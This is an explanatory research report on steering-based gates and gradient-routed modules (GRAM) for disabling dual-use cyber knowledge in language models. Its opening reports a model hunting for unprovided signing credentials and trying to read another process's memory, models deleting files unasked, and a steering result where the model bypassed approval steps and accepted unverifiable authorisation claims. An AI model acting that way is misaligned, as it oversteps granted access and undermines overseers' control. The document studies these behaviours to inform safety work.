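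In a session that Anthropic studied, a user asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no signing credentials. When the model reported this, the user replied that it had managed before. The model then searched for credentials that nobody had given it, and finally tried to read them from the memory of another running program. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested reading that memory.

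Anthropic reran the session many times, adding or subtracting the feature's direction at every token, and recorded how often the model kept searching and how often it refused. Both changes made the model search less. When the feature was suppressed, the model didn't consider reading the memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. When the feature was moderately amplified, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

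Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the idea of the act and disapproval of it. In this account, amplifying the feature slightly makes the act more salient, so the model is more likely to try it, while strong amplification activates a circuit for guilt and refusal that can override the act. Anthropic compared the feature with its directions for emotions, and the ten most similar were all unpleasant and agitated, such as "disgusted" and "enraged". That fits the explanation, but the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, and Anthropic doesn't report tracing the refusal circuit.

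A developer who wants to stop a model from writing dangerous code might well suppress a feature like this one. Suppressing it worked in the credentials session, but there the user had asked for something harmless, which the model could do by ordinary means. When a user asks for an exploit, the model can't complete the task without writing one. Suppressing the feature could then make the model worse at writing the exploit, less likely to refuse, or both. We can't tell which from this experiment, because it tested an action the model took unasked, in one session.

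Features with no obvious link to security also affected the model's restraint. Anthropic took real sessions in which the model had acted destructively, such as by deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete, and resampled them from just before the destructive action. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect.

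These effects may not last from one model version to the next. Anthropic found that features' causal effects often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. It also found no clear relationship between a feature's causal effect and how much its activity changed during this stage. So even if a feature still activates on the same text after an update, a developer can't assume that its gate still works. The gate may need refitting and retesting for every new model.

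### Whether a weaker danger signal means weaker refusal

Refusal might depend on a separate signal that a gate could leave alone. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, represents the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse along nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.16. But the harm direction can still influence refusal. Adding it in Qwen2.5-14B flipped 33% of the model's replies to the opposite judgement. Llama-3.1-8B seemed to behave similarly at first, but adding the harm direction flipped no replies in a stricter test with a random direction as a control. The causal evidence therefore comes from one model, and from adding the harm signal rather than removing it.

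Anthropic suppressed three directions associated with Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested, on 200 scenarios from its automated safety audits that included requests for misuse. Suppressing one direction had a clear effect, making the model more readily accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify, bypass approval steps and cooperate with misuse. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often noted a concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway.

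That would be a serious side effect for a cyber gate, since an attacker can easily claim to be an authorised tester. However, Anthropic also suppressed five control directions, taken from pairs of sentences such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Suppressing these changed the overall misbehaviour score by a comparable or smaller amount, so some of the increase may come from disturbing the activations in any direction. Anthropic also warns that its test-awareness directions may carry other signals.

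A developer could instead try to strengthen a model's tendency to refuse. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) did this in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* by amplifying SAE features that control refusal. The model became more resistant to jailbreaks, both in single messages and over several turns, but its general capabilities declined.

### Measuring side effects across 67 behaviours

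Most steering studies check a few side effects chosen in advance. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of many behaviours affected all the others. They listed 67 behaviours, including coding habits, thoroughness, conciseness and refusal, and tested three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a steering direction for each behaviour the usual way, as the difference between average activations. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of these directions reliably changed the intended behaviour.

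They then steered with each working direction on 96 prompts, at five strengths, with four answers per strength. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. For each prompt $p$, the researchers fitted a line to show how the score for behaviour $j$ changed as they steered behaviour $i$ more strongly. The side effect is the average slope of those lines:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\hat{\beta}_{ijp}$$

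Here $\hat{\beta}_{ijp}$ is the slope for one prompt and $P$ is 96. Multiplying $M_{ij}$ by the range of usable strengths gives the total change in score.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so steering one behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, though a few exceeded a full point. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so nearly all of these effects came from the particular directions used rather than from simply disturbing the activations.

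Some behaviours were much easier to isolate than others. In the smallest model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only 9. That is encouraging for gates that act on harm detection, although one of the 9 could still be important.

Ong and colleagues found that developers can't reliably avoid side effects by choosing a direction that points away from everything they want to preserve. Cosine similarity between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five related measures explained 23%. One reason is that the similarity between two directions is the same whichever one is steered, while the side effects often differ. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among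 pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18–26% had opposite effects like these.

The same problem applied to refusal. Directions more similar to the refusal direction didn't increase refusal more, so low similarity is no evidence that a gate will leave refusal unchanged.

These results depend on the judgement of language models. A second model's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the first's, but blind human ratings reproduced the order of scores on only four of fifteen prominent behaviours. The evidence that side effects are widespread is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of any one of them.

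Ong and colleagues also kept steering weak enough to avoid garbled text. Bas and Novak (2025) tested a wider range of strengths in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, using 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. As steering grew stronger, the target behaviour usually strengthened and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant. Average coherence was 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The steering average includes strengths that no sensible developer would use, but the results show why stronger steering may not fix a gate that works only partly.

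### Why one feature moves others

Side effects are hard to avoid because models store many features in overlapping patterns, which is called superposition. In three-dimensional space, only three directions can be at right angles to one another, so a fourth must overlap with at least one of them. A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, but an SAE may find tens of thousands of features in them, so many of their directions overlap.

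Suppose features $f$ and $g$ have directions $v_f$ and $v_g$ of length 1, with cosine similarity $c$. Adding $\alpha v_f$ to an activation $h$ changes the amount of $g$ in it as follows:

$$(h + \alpha v_f)\cdot v_g = h \cdot v_g + \alpha c$$

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap for 100 features related to refusal in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. A feature's similarity to its closest neighbour averaged 0.39. At that similarity, pushing a feature down by 500, roughly what Khoriaty and colleagues did in their clamping experiment, would push its neighbour down by about 195.

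A feature's neighbours may have closely related meanings. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports a replication of some of Anthropic's early SAE work using Llama 3.1, in which features on similar themes were difficult to tell apart. Steering the model was possible, but the result was sensitive to the layer, steering strength and context. For a cyber gate, the neighbours of an "exploit" feature could easily include features for finding or fixing security flaws.

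The overlap also matters in later layers. A later feature $j$ responds to some changes in the residual stream and ignores others. If $g_j$ is its gradient, which describes the changes it responds to, then for small pushes its activity changes by about

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, g_j \cdot v_f$$

If a direction overlaps with the gradients of many later features, suppressing or amplifying it will change all of them, even if it has few close neighbours in its own layer.

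Side effects also arise when different tasks use the same feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) identifies features that recur across several tasks in which a model must infer a pattern from examples in its prompt. Ablating nine of these features reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The task therefore needed those nine features. If other tasks need them too, gating them would harm those tasks even if every feature had a perfectly separate direction.

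Ong and colleagues' results also suggest that many side effects have a common origin. A single pattern, in which the model either explained more and took more initiative or became terser, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. A gate that happened to make a model terser could leave it able to find a bug but less likely to explain the cause. Correcting for this pattern wouldn't be enough, though, because roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed it from the data.

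Tests on easy tasks can miss the damage done by suppressing features. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), researchers suppressed pairs of features from a set of three. Most pairs left recipes and instructions about tyres readable, but every pair broke the model's explanation of an engine. Suppressing any one of the three features more strongly also broke that explanation. A gated model might likewise fix a typo but fail on a bug that takes several steps of reasoning to understand.

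### Predicting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues tried to forecast side effects from ordinary text, without steering the model. They fitted a matrix $W$ that estimates how an activation in one layer carries through to a later layer, and trained a probe $r_j$ on the later layer for each behaviour. The predicted effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

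Steering should strengthen the behaviour if the result is positive and weaken it if the result is negative. For example, if the push arrives in the later layer as $(2, -1)$ and the probe is $(1, 3)$, the result is $2 - 3 = -1$, so steering should weaken the behaviour.

For the tenth of effects that the method predicted would be largest, it got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method was worse at predicting size. Some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering, and ranking behaviours by their average sensitivity identified the largest effects better than the method did. However, that ranking requires running the steering experiments that a forecast is supposed to replace.

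*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) made predictions for individual SAE features, which are closer to what a gate would act on. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B, and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a feature changes the model's output from one text to another. Collateral spread is the number of later features that change by more than a small threshold. Duan also divided this number by the size of the change in output.

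The predictions used statistics available before steering, including how much a feature's neighbours crowd its direction, which features tend to be active with it and how directly it affects the model's next token. This table shows the correlation between predicted and measured values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

| Model | Stability | Number of later features changed |
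|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Duan then used the predictions to choose features and tested them on new text. In Llama, the features predicted to perform best caused about 26% less collateral change per unit of effect than those predicted to perform worst, but weren't significantly more stable. In Gemma, the reduction was only about 4%. Crowding was the most useful statistic in GPT-2-small, while a feature's direct effect on the next token best predicted collateral change in Llama, so a developer would have to refit the predictor for each model and SAE.

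Duan counted changes in features, which may not affect anything a user would notice. Duan also added each feature's direction at a single token and at modest strength. Clamping a feature far below zero throughout a long coding session could have quite different effects.

Khan and colleagues used similar geometry to predict how hard a developer must push a feature, but left side effects to future work. For each feature, they found the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Features with crowded directions generally needed less strength, with a correlation of −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.16 to −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, there was no relationship among the features that responded.

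Khan and colleagues think some features are easy to steer because pushing them also moves their neighbours. In the Gemma-2-9B test, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. If they are right, a feature may seem unusually effective as a control because steering it moves several related features at once. They only amplified features, so the same may not hold for suppression. But the result is a reason to be suspicious of a gate that works at a very low strength, especially as Duan found that crowding predicted more collateral change in GPT-2-small.

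### Checks before using a gate

Forecasts can help a developer decide what to test first, but they are wrong too often to replace testing. A cyber gate should pass at least these checks, each run with the gate on and off.

| Ability | What to measure | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Secure coding | Share of programs that work and contain no known flaw | The model no longer recognises unsafe code as something to avoid |
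| Debugging | Share of bugs the model reproduces and explains correctly | The gate also suppresses the skill of triggering a flaw |
| Patching | Share of patches that close the flaw and pass the program's other tests | Patches look right but don't work |
| General ability | Accuracy on hard reasoning, long documents and ordinary programming | A strong push damages the model broadly |
| Refusal of other harmful requests | Refusal rates for each category of harm, and for harmless requests that sound similar | The gate weakens restraint outside cybersecurity |

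The refusal check needs to cover several categories of request because refusal seems to have more than one mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11 refusal directions that produce different types of refusal when used for steering. A gate could leave a model as strict as before about malware and make it more permissive about something else. The check should also include requests from users who claim to be authorised. For example, one prompt Ong and colleagues used came from a supposed penetration tester who wanted an explanation of a common attack on login pages.

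AI companies already run many of these tests. Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers harmful and harmless requests, malicious use of its coding tool and several programming benchmarks. To test a gate, the company would need to repeat them at and near the strength it plans to use, because the "risky code" feature sometimes had opposite effects at different strengths. It should also run a control gate that changes the model's activations by the same amount in an unrelated direction, to find out how much of the damage would occur whichever feature was targeted.

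Detecting rare damage requires large samples. If a gate spoils none of $n$ tasks, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of damage is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes 300 tasks, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,500 (the limit in the earlier example with 100 attacks per million requests) takes about 31,500. Models also fail some tasks by chance, so the developer has to run the ungated model more than once to see how often its results change between runs.

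A conditional gate is easier to test than a permanent weight edit because it does nothing until its condition is met. The developer can count how often it triggers on a large sample of ordinary work and then examine only those cases. If it triggers on 1 in 1,000 patching tasks and spoils a tenth of those, it spoils 1 in 10,000 overall. A permanent weight edit could affect any task, so the developer can't narrow the testing in this way.

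## Training a model so that a capability can be switched off

The gates described so far start from a finished model, in which training may have spread a capability across billions of weights. A developer can instead choose before training which weights will hold the capability. For example, the developer can reserve some weights for cybersecurity, make most of the learning from cybersecurity text happen in them, and later disable them for users who shouldn't have the capability. Nobody then has to search the trained model for the circuit to switch off.

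### Controlling where a model learns

Each training step has two parts. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token at every point in a text. In the backward pass, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, which is called the gradient, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Normally any text can change any weight, so what a model learns about exploits gets mixed with everything else it learns.

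Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these changes, depending on the text. The backward pass works from the model's output towards its input. For a component $v$ that feeds into later components $u$, gradient routing calculates

$$\tilde{g}_v(x) = \sum_u \alpha_{v,u}(x)\, \tilde{g}_u(x)\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

where $\tilde{g}$ is the gradient after routing and the developer chooses the numbers $\alpha$ for each kind of text $x$. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If $\alpha$ is 0 on some path, the text can't change any weights through that path. The forward pass stays the same.

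In one test, Cloud and colleagues added spare neurons to a small model and trained it on children's stories. They used gradient routing so that stories mentioning forests or trees mostly changed the spare neurons, which they deleted after training. When they had labelled every such story, leaving those stories out of the training data removed the knowledge more robustly than gradient routing did. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than leaving out the labelled stories did, but the model performed somewhat worse on other stories.

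Cloud and colleagues call the likely reason "absorption". Once training on labelled stories has built useful features in the spare neurons, those neurons also help predict unlabelled stories, which leaves less error for the rest of the model to learn from. In another experiment, they routed only the token "California" to a single position in the residual stream. Tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ended up closely aligned with that position.

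Deletion was much less selective in their largest test. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small region of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They measured loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion damaged the whole model. After some repair training on web text and a little retraining on biology, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before deletion on biology text and 0.03 higher on web text.

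Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a cleaner version called selective gradient masking. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology, then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. The training program treated each article according to its label:

- **Biology:** It calculated all the gradients as usual, then set them to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. Only the reserved part learned.
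- **Not biology:** It switched off the reserved part, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it.
- **Unlabelled:** It trained the whole model normally.

After training, Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved weights and measured how much biology text it took to bring the model back to the level of one trained on everything.

| How biology was removed | Biology text needed to restore it |
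|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, was easy to reverse. Selective gradient masking was as hard to reverse as the stricter data filter, and the model still learned from the medicine and chemistry articles that the filter removed. Masking needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

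The method also worked well when some labels were missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories, reserving weights for Spanish but leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was about as good as an ordinary model's after training on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

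### How GRAM works

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea from one removable part to several. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, which developed the method with Anthropic. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds a small module for each dual-use subject to every MLP block, so that the output of the block becomes

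$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the core MLP, which holds general knowledge, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is a switch set to 0 or 1, and $m_1$ is always 1. In the main experiment, the core was 6,400 neurons wide and each of the four modules was 640.

Suppose the entries of $m$ stand for core, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp (a programming language), in that order. An ordinary user gets $m = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, and a user with access to cybersecurity gets $m = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0)$. The developer trains and stores one model but can give these two users different capabilities.

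Training uses the same switches, plus rules about which weights may learn. Here is what happens with a batch of cybersecurity papers:

1. The training program switches on the core and the cybersecurity module, so $m = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0)$, and the model predicts the next tokens from their combined output.
2. It always updates the cybersecurity module to reduce the error.
3. With probability 0.5, it also updates the core and the other shared weights, such as the attention heads. Otherwise it leaves them frozen.
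4. The other three modules are off and learn nothing.

A batch of general web pages works differently:

1. The core is on and always learns.
2. In 80% of these batches, all the modules are off, so $m = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$.
3. In the other 20%, the training program also switches on one module at random, and that module learns too. If it picks virology, $m = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)$.

The random module makes the core's performance on general text less dependent on which modules are on. Freezing the core half the time during cybersecurity batches pushes more cybersecurity knowledge into the cybersecurity module. The core is still trained on some cybersecurity text, so GRAM relies partly on the module learning the subject faster than the core does.

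### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues judged each version of the model by its loss on new text. Because the same difference in loss can mean very different things for different subjects and model sizes, they converted each loss into a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training a standard model had completed when it reached that loss. The standard model has no modules and trains on all the data.

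They record the standard model's loss on a subject as training goes on and fit a curve to it, where $s$ is the number of training steps and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Turning the curve around gives the number of steps that corresponds to a loss $\ell$:

$$s(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

The compute ratio is this number for the model being tested, divided by the same number for the fully trained standard model. A ratio of 1 means the two models predict text on the subject equally well.

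As an invented example, suppose $s_0$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The standard model finishes with a loss of 3.00 on cybersecurity text, and a GRAM model with its cybersecurity module off has a loss of 3.15. The compute ratio is then

$$\left(\frac{3.00}{3.15}\right)^{1/0.1} \approx 0.61$$

The gated model is as good as the standard model was 61% of the way through training. The typical probability it gives to the correct next token ($e^{-\ell}$) is only slightly lower, at 4.3% compared with the standard model's 5.0%. Loss improves slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can produce a large difference in compute ratio.

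A perfect gate would bring the ratio on a removed subject down to 0, but no method could realistically do this, because a model that has never seen a security paper can still predict much of one from its knowledge of English and programming. The practical standard is data filtering, which means training a separate model without the unwanted text.

### Switching story topics on and off

The first experiment used two million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules in a model with 26 million parameters and treated the other 44 as general data. They compared GRAM with five other methods, including these three:

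- **Data filtering** trains a new model for each combination of topics.
- **LoRA adapters** are small additions to the weights. The researchers trained a model on general stories only, froze it, and then trained one adapter for each special topic.
- **MaxEnt** is a post-hoc unlearning method, so it starts from a model that has learned everything. It trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token in unwanted text, while preserving its predictions elsewhere.

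They also fine-tuned each model on 128 text samples from each removed topic, as an attacker might, to see how much of the capability came back. All the figures in this table are compute ratios.

| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
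| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was within about 0.02 of data filtering on every measure. Fine-tuning closed about 38% of the gap between the gated GRAM model and the standard model, compared with 89% for MaxEnt. MaxEnt had mostly hidden the knowledge, while GRAM had kept much of it out of the remaining weights.

For example, one prompt described a boy who hears a strange whirring outside before dawn. The model wrote that he went outside and met a small alien when the module for alien stories was on, but that he saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

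The results depended on how often the core was frozen. When the core learned from every batch on a special topic, the ratio rose to 1.04 for kept topics, but also to 0.89 for removed topics. When the core learned from none of these batches, the ratios fell to 0.88 and 0.69. A developer can therefore get stronger removal by giving up some performance. GRAM also continued to work with up to 20 removable topics, though it separated them somewhat less well.

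### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second experiment is closer to real use. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four subjects. They included Lisp as a stand-in for specialised code, such as a company's private software.

GRAM and LoRA both came close to data filtering's results on general text, kept subjects, and removed subjects. GRAM covered five combinations of subjects with one training run, while data filtering needed five. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from a removed subject, GRAM resisted relearning it about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. This was a limited attack, and an attacker with much more data would probably recover part of the capability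 even from a model never trained on the subject.

Removing a module mainly affected the model's predictions of specialist words. In a sample sentence about attacks, removing the cybersecurity module made the model much worse at predicting words such as "attack" and "misclassify" but hardly changed its predictions of ordinary words. This is good evidence that the effect was selective within that sentence, but Roland and colleagues chose their sample sentences to illustrate it.

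GRAM's four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and they worked well together even though training had never used more than one at a time. The model was as good at virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on. LoRA adapters, by contrast, interfered with one another, and performance fell on every subject when all four were active.

The researchers then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general language from any text, whereas larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge that a module can hold.

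This trend is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The ratio compares each model with a standard model of the same size, and Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects. The attack's fixed size also partly explains the apparent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. The attack always used half a million tokens, which was about 22% of a subject's training text for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. The two largest sizes also had only one run each.

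### When half the labels are missing

A developer will never find every exploit in a training set of billions of documents. To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed half the labels at random and trained models with 400 million parameters. Data filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general data, so those models learned from about 10 million tokens on each subject they were meant to avoid. For unlabelled text, GRAM switched on the core and all the modules and trained them all.

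With every module off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both data filtering and LoRA. This is GRAM's clearest advantage, and absorption is the likely explanation, although Roland and colleagues haven't tested that directly. GRAM's ratio on general text was also slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

A labelling system would probably find obvious exploit collections but miss attack code buried in bug reports, forum posts and test suites, so the missing labels wouldn't be random. If the missed examples differ too much from the labelled ones, the cybersecurity module may not absorb them. The researchers list this kind of labelling error as an open question. They also tested only the version with all modules off, so the result doesn't show whether each module still held the knowledge of its own subject and could be switched on separately.

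### Settings between on and off

A module doesn't have to be fully on or off. Roland and colleagues multiplied the output of one module by a number $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + t\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

As $t$ rose from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on that module's subject rose steadily to about 1, and the ratio on general text hardly changed. The ratio on virology text reached 0.98 with the module fully on.

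A developer could use a middle setting for customers who have passed some checks but not the strictest ones. In cybersecurity this would be a crude compromise, because turning a module halfway down weakens everything in it, so the model may get worse at patches as well as exploits. The experiment also measured only average prediction error. A model at $t = 0.5$ might retain half the facts, or it might give answers that look right but contain subtle mistakes. Such mistakes would be much worse for a security engineer than a refusal.

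### LoRA adapters and other ways to isolate knowledge

LoRA is a serious alternative to GRAM. It is simpler, because the developer trains a model on filtered data in the usual way and adds the adapters later. It can also isolate a subject more strictly, because the frozen core is never trained on the labelled text. In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, LoRA had a compute ratio of 0.61 on removed subjects and GRAM had 0.69. GRAM did better on general text and on the subjects it kept.

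The difference comes from how the two methods train, not from the shape of their removable parts. When Roland and colleagues built GRAM with adapters instead of small MLPs, or attached small MLPs to a frozen model, the results hardly changed. LoRA may be the better choice if a developer has good labels and needs only one capability at a time. GRAM works better when labels are missing or users need several capabilities at once.

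Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, developed a related method for removing individual sources. They trained a model with a billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons that were always on and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. Every article used 100 sinks, picked by a random number generator seeded with the article's title. Two articles had only 1.25 sinks in common on average.

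Unlike GRAM, this method never freezes the shared neurons. Training on other articles keeps changing them, which interferes with what they learn about any one article. An article's own sinks face less interference, so they learn its unusual facts first. Facts that many articles repeat end up in the shared neurons. When Ghosal and colleagues switched from an article's sinks to those of the most similar other article, the model lost most of the facts found only in the original article but kept those that other articles also contained. It behaved much like a model retrained without the article.

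They also treated all seven Harry Potter books as one source. With its sinks off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them. An ordinary unlearning method failed within 10 steps of fine-tuning.

The method is a poor fit for exploits unless the developer treats all exploit text as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with Harry Potter. Hundreds of articles may teach the same exploit technique, and if each counts as a separate source, the technique will end up in the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues have not solved the problem of removing something that doesn't match a source defined before training.

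GRAM has the same drawback, because a developer who later thinks of a new dangerous subject can't simply add a switch for knowledge already in the model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to add one in models that use "experts", parallel MLPs of which only a few are active for each token. The method moves hazardous knowledge into new experts and then removes those experts. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on questions about the hazardous subject, because masking controls where new learning goes and doesn't erase knowledge already in the original experts. Two further mechanisms reduced the amount of hazardous knowledge that remained.

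### How far the results apply to exploits

None of the GRAM experiments tested exploit writing. The cybersecurity data were about 40 million tokens of arXiv preprints on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. Much of that is ordinary computer science, and the security papers cover defence as well as attack. The sample sentence about attacks described fooling machine-learning classifiers, which has little to do with exploiting a software flaw. Switching off this module would remove knowledge of academic research on computer systems, some of which defenders need.

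The general data contained 13.4 billion tokens of web text and 2.4 billion tokens of code in languages other than Lisp. The code alone had 60 times as many tokens as the cybersecurity papers. Both sources probably included security tutorials and some working exploits, and the core could learn from all of them.

Rathi and Radford (2026) show how much this matters with a stricter filtering experiment in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used a classifier to find medical text throughout a large web collection and prevented their models from learning it. When they removed individual medical tokens, a model with 1.8 billion parameters was as bad at medicine as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents, it was only as bad as an ordinary model trained with about one 30th. The subject and method differ from GRAM's,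 so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that switching off a module will remove far more of a capability if the developer also finds the relevant text scattered through the general data.

Next-token loss is also a weak measure of whether a model can break into a computer. There is some evidence that the two are connected, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. But a model that fails an exam might still build an exploit through trial and error. Loss is an equally weak measure of whether a model remains useful to defenders. GRAM's score on general text stayed high, but web pages made up about 83% of the general training data. If the test text had a similar mix, the score could stay high even if the model became clearly worse at debugging security flaws.

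All the GRAM models had also learned only to continue text, without the training commercial models get to follow instructions, use tools or refuse requests. Roland and colleagues don't know whether these later stages would strengthen or weaken the separation. This uncertainty is a particular problem for exploits, because models probably learn much of their skill at long programming tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A developer might have to route that learning into the module as well.

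*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments that routed unwanted behaviour into removable adapters on models that had already been through ordinary training. The models had up to 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and up to 32 billion for other fine-tuning. The technique therefore looks practical for larger models, although removing an unwanted behaviour is different from removing a dual-use skill.

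A model may need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise requests about it, so removing that knowledge could also weaken refusal. Rathi and Radford found that the effect on refusal depended on how they filtered the training data. After refusal training, models that had never seen the medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as ordinary models and still answered other questions. Models trained without whole medical documents struggled to tell medical questions from others and refused many harmless questions.

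*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. To test GRAM on exploits, a developer would train the module on exploit text, leave debugging and patching in the general data, and then compare the model's exploits and patches with the module on and off. A model with 5 billion parameters is probably too weak to build serious exploits, so a convincing test would need a training run closer to the size of a commercial one.

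### When attack and defence need the same knowledge

The most serious objection to GRAM is that a dangerous capability may be entangled with useful ones. If writing an exploit and writing a patch depend on the same skill, a switch can't disable that skill for one and keep it for the other. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible with any method in such cases, and Anthropic describes this as a deeper open problem that also affects data filtering.

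Cloud and colleagues agree that some trade-off is unavoidable, but think gradient routing could give a better one than filtering. A filter that removes everything useful for bioweapons might have to remove so much biology that the model becomes useless to biologists. With routing, the model can still learn general biology, and a module could hold a narrower set of abilities.

For exploits, the result depends on which text the model learns the shared skill from. For example, working out how a program arranges its data in memory helps with both writing exploits and debugging crashes. If the model can learn this skill well from ordinary programming text, the core will learn it, and it will remain when the cybersecurity module is off. If the model learns it mainly from exploit write-ups, the module will hold much of it, and people debugging crashes will also lose it when the module is off.

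General code is so much more plentiful than exploit text that most shared skills would probably end up in the core. GRAM would then do little harm to defenders but might fail to stop a capable attacker. In filter terms, it would have a low false positive rate and poor recall. Gaining control of memory is still the best candidate for a module, but the model would keep the planning and testing skills that an exploit also requires.

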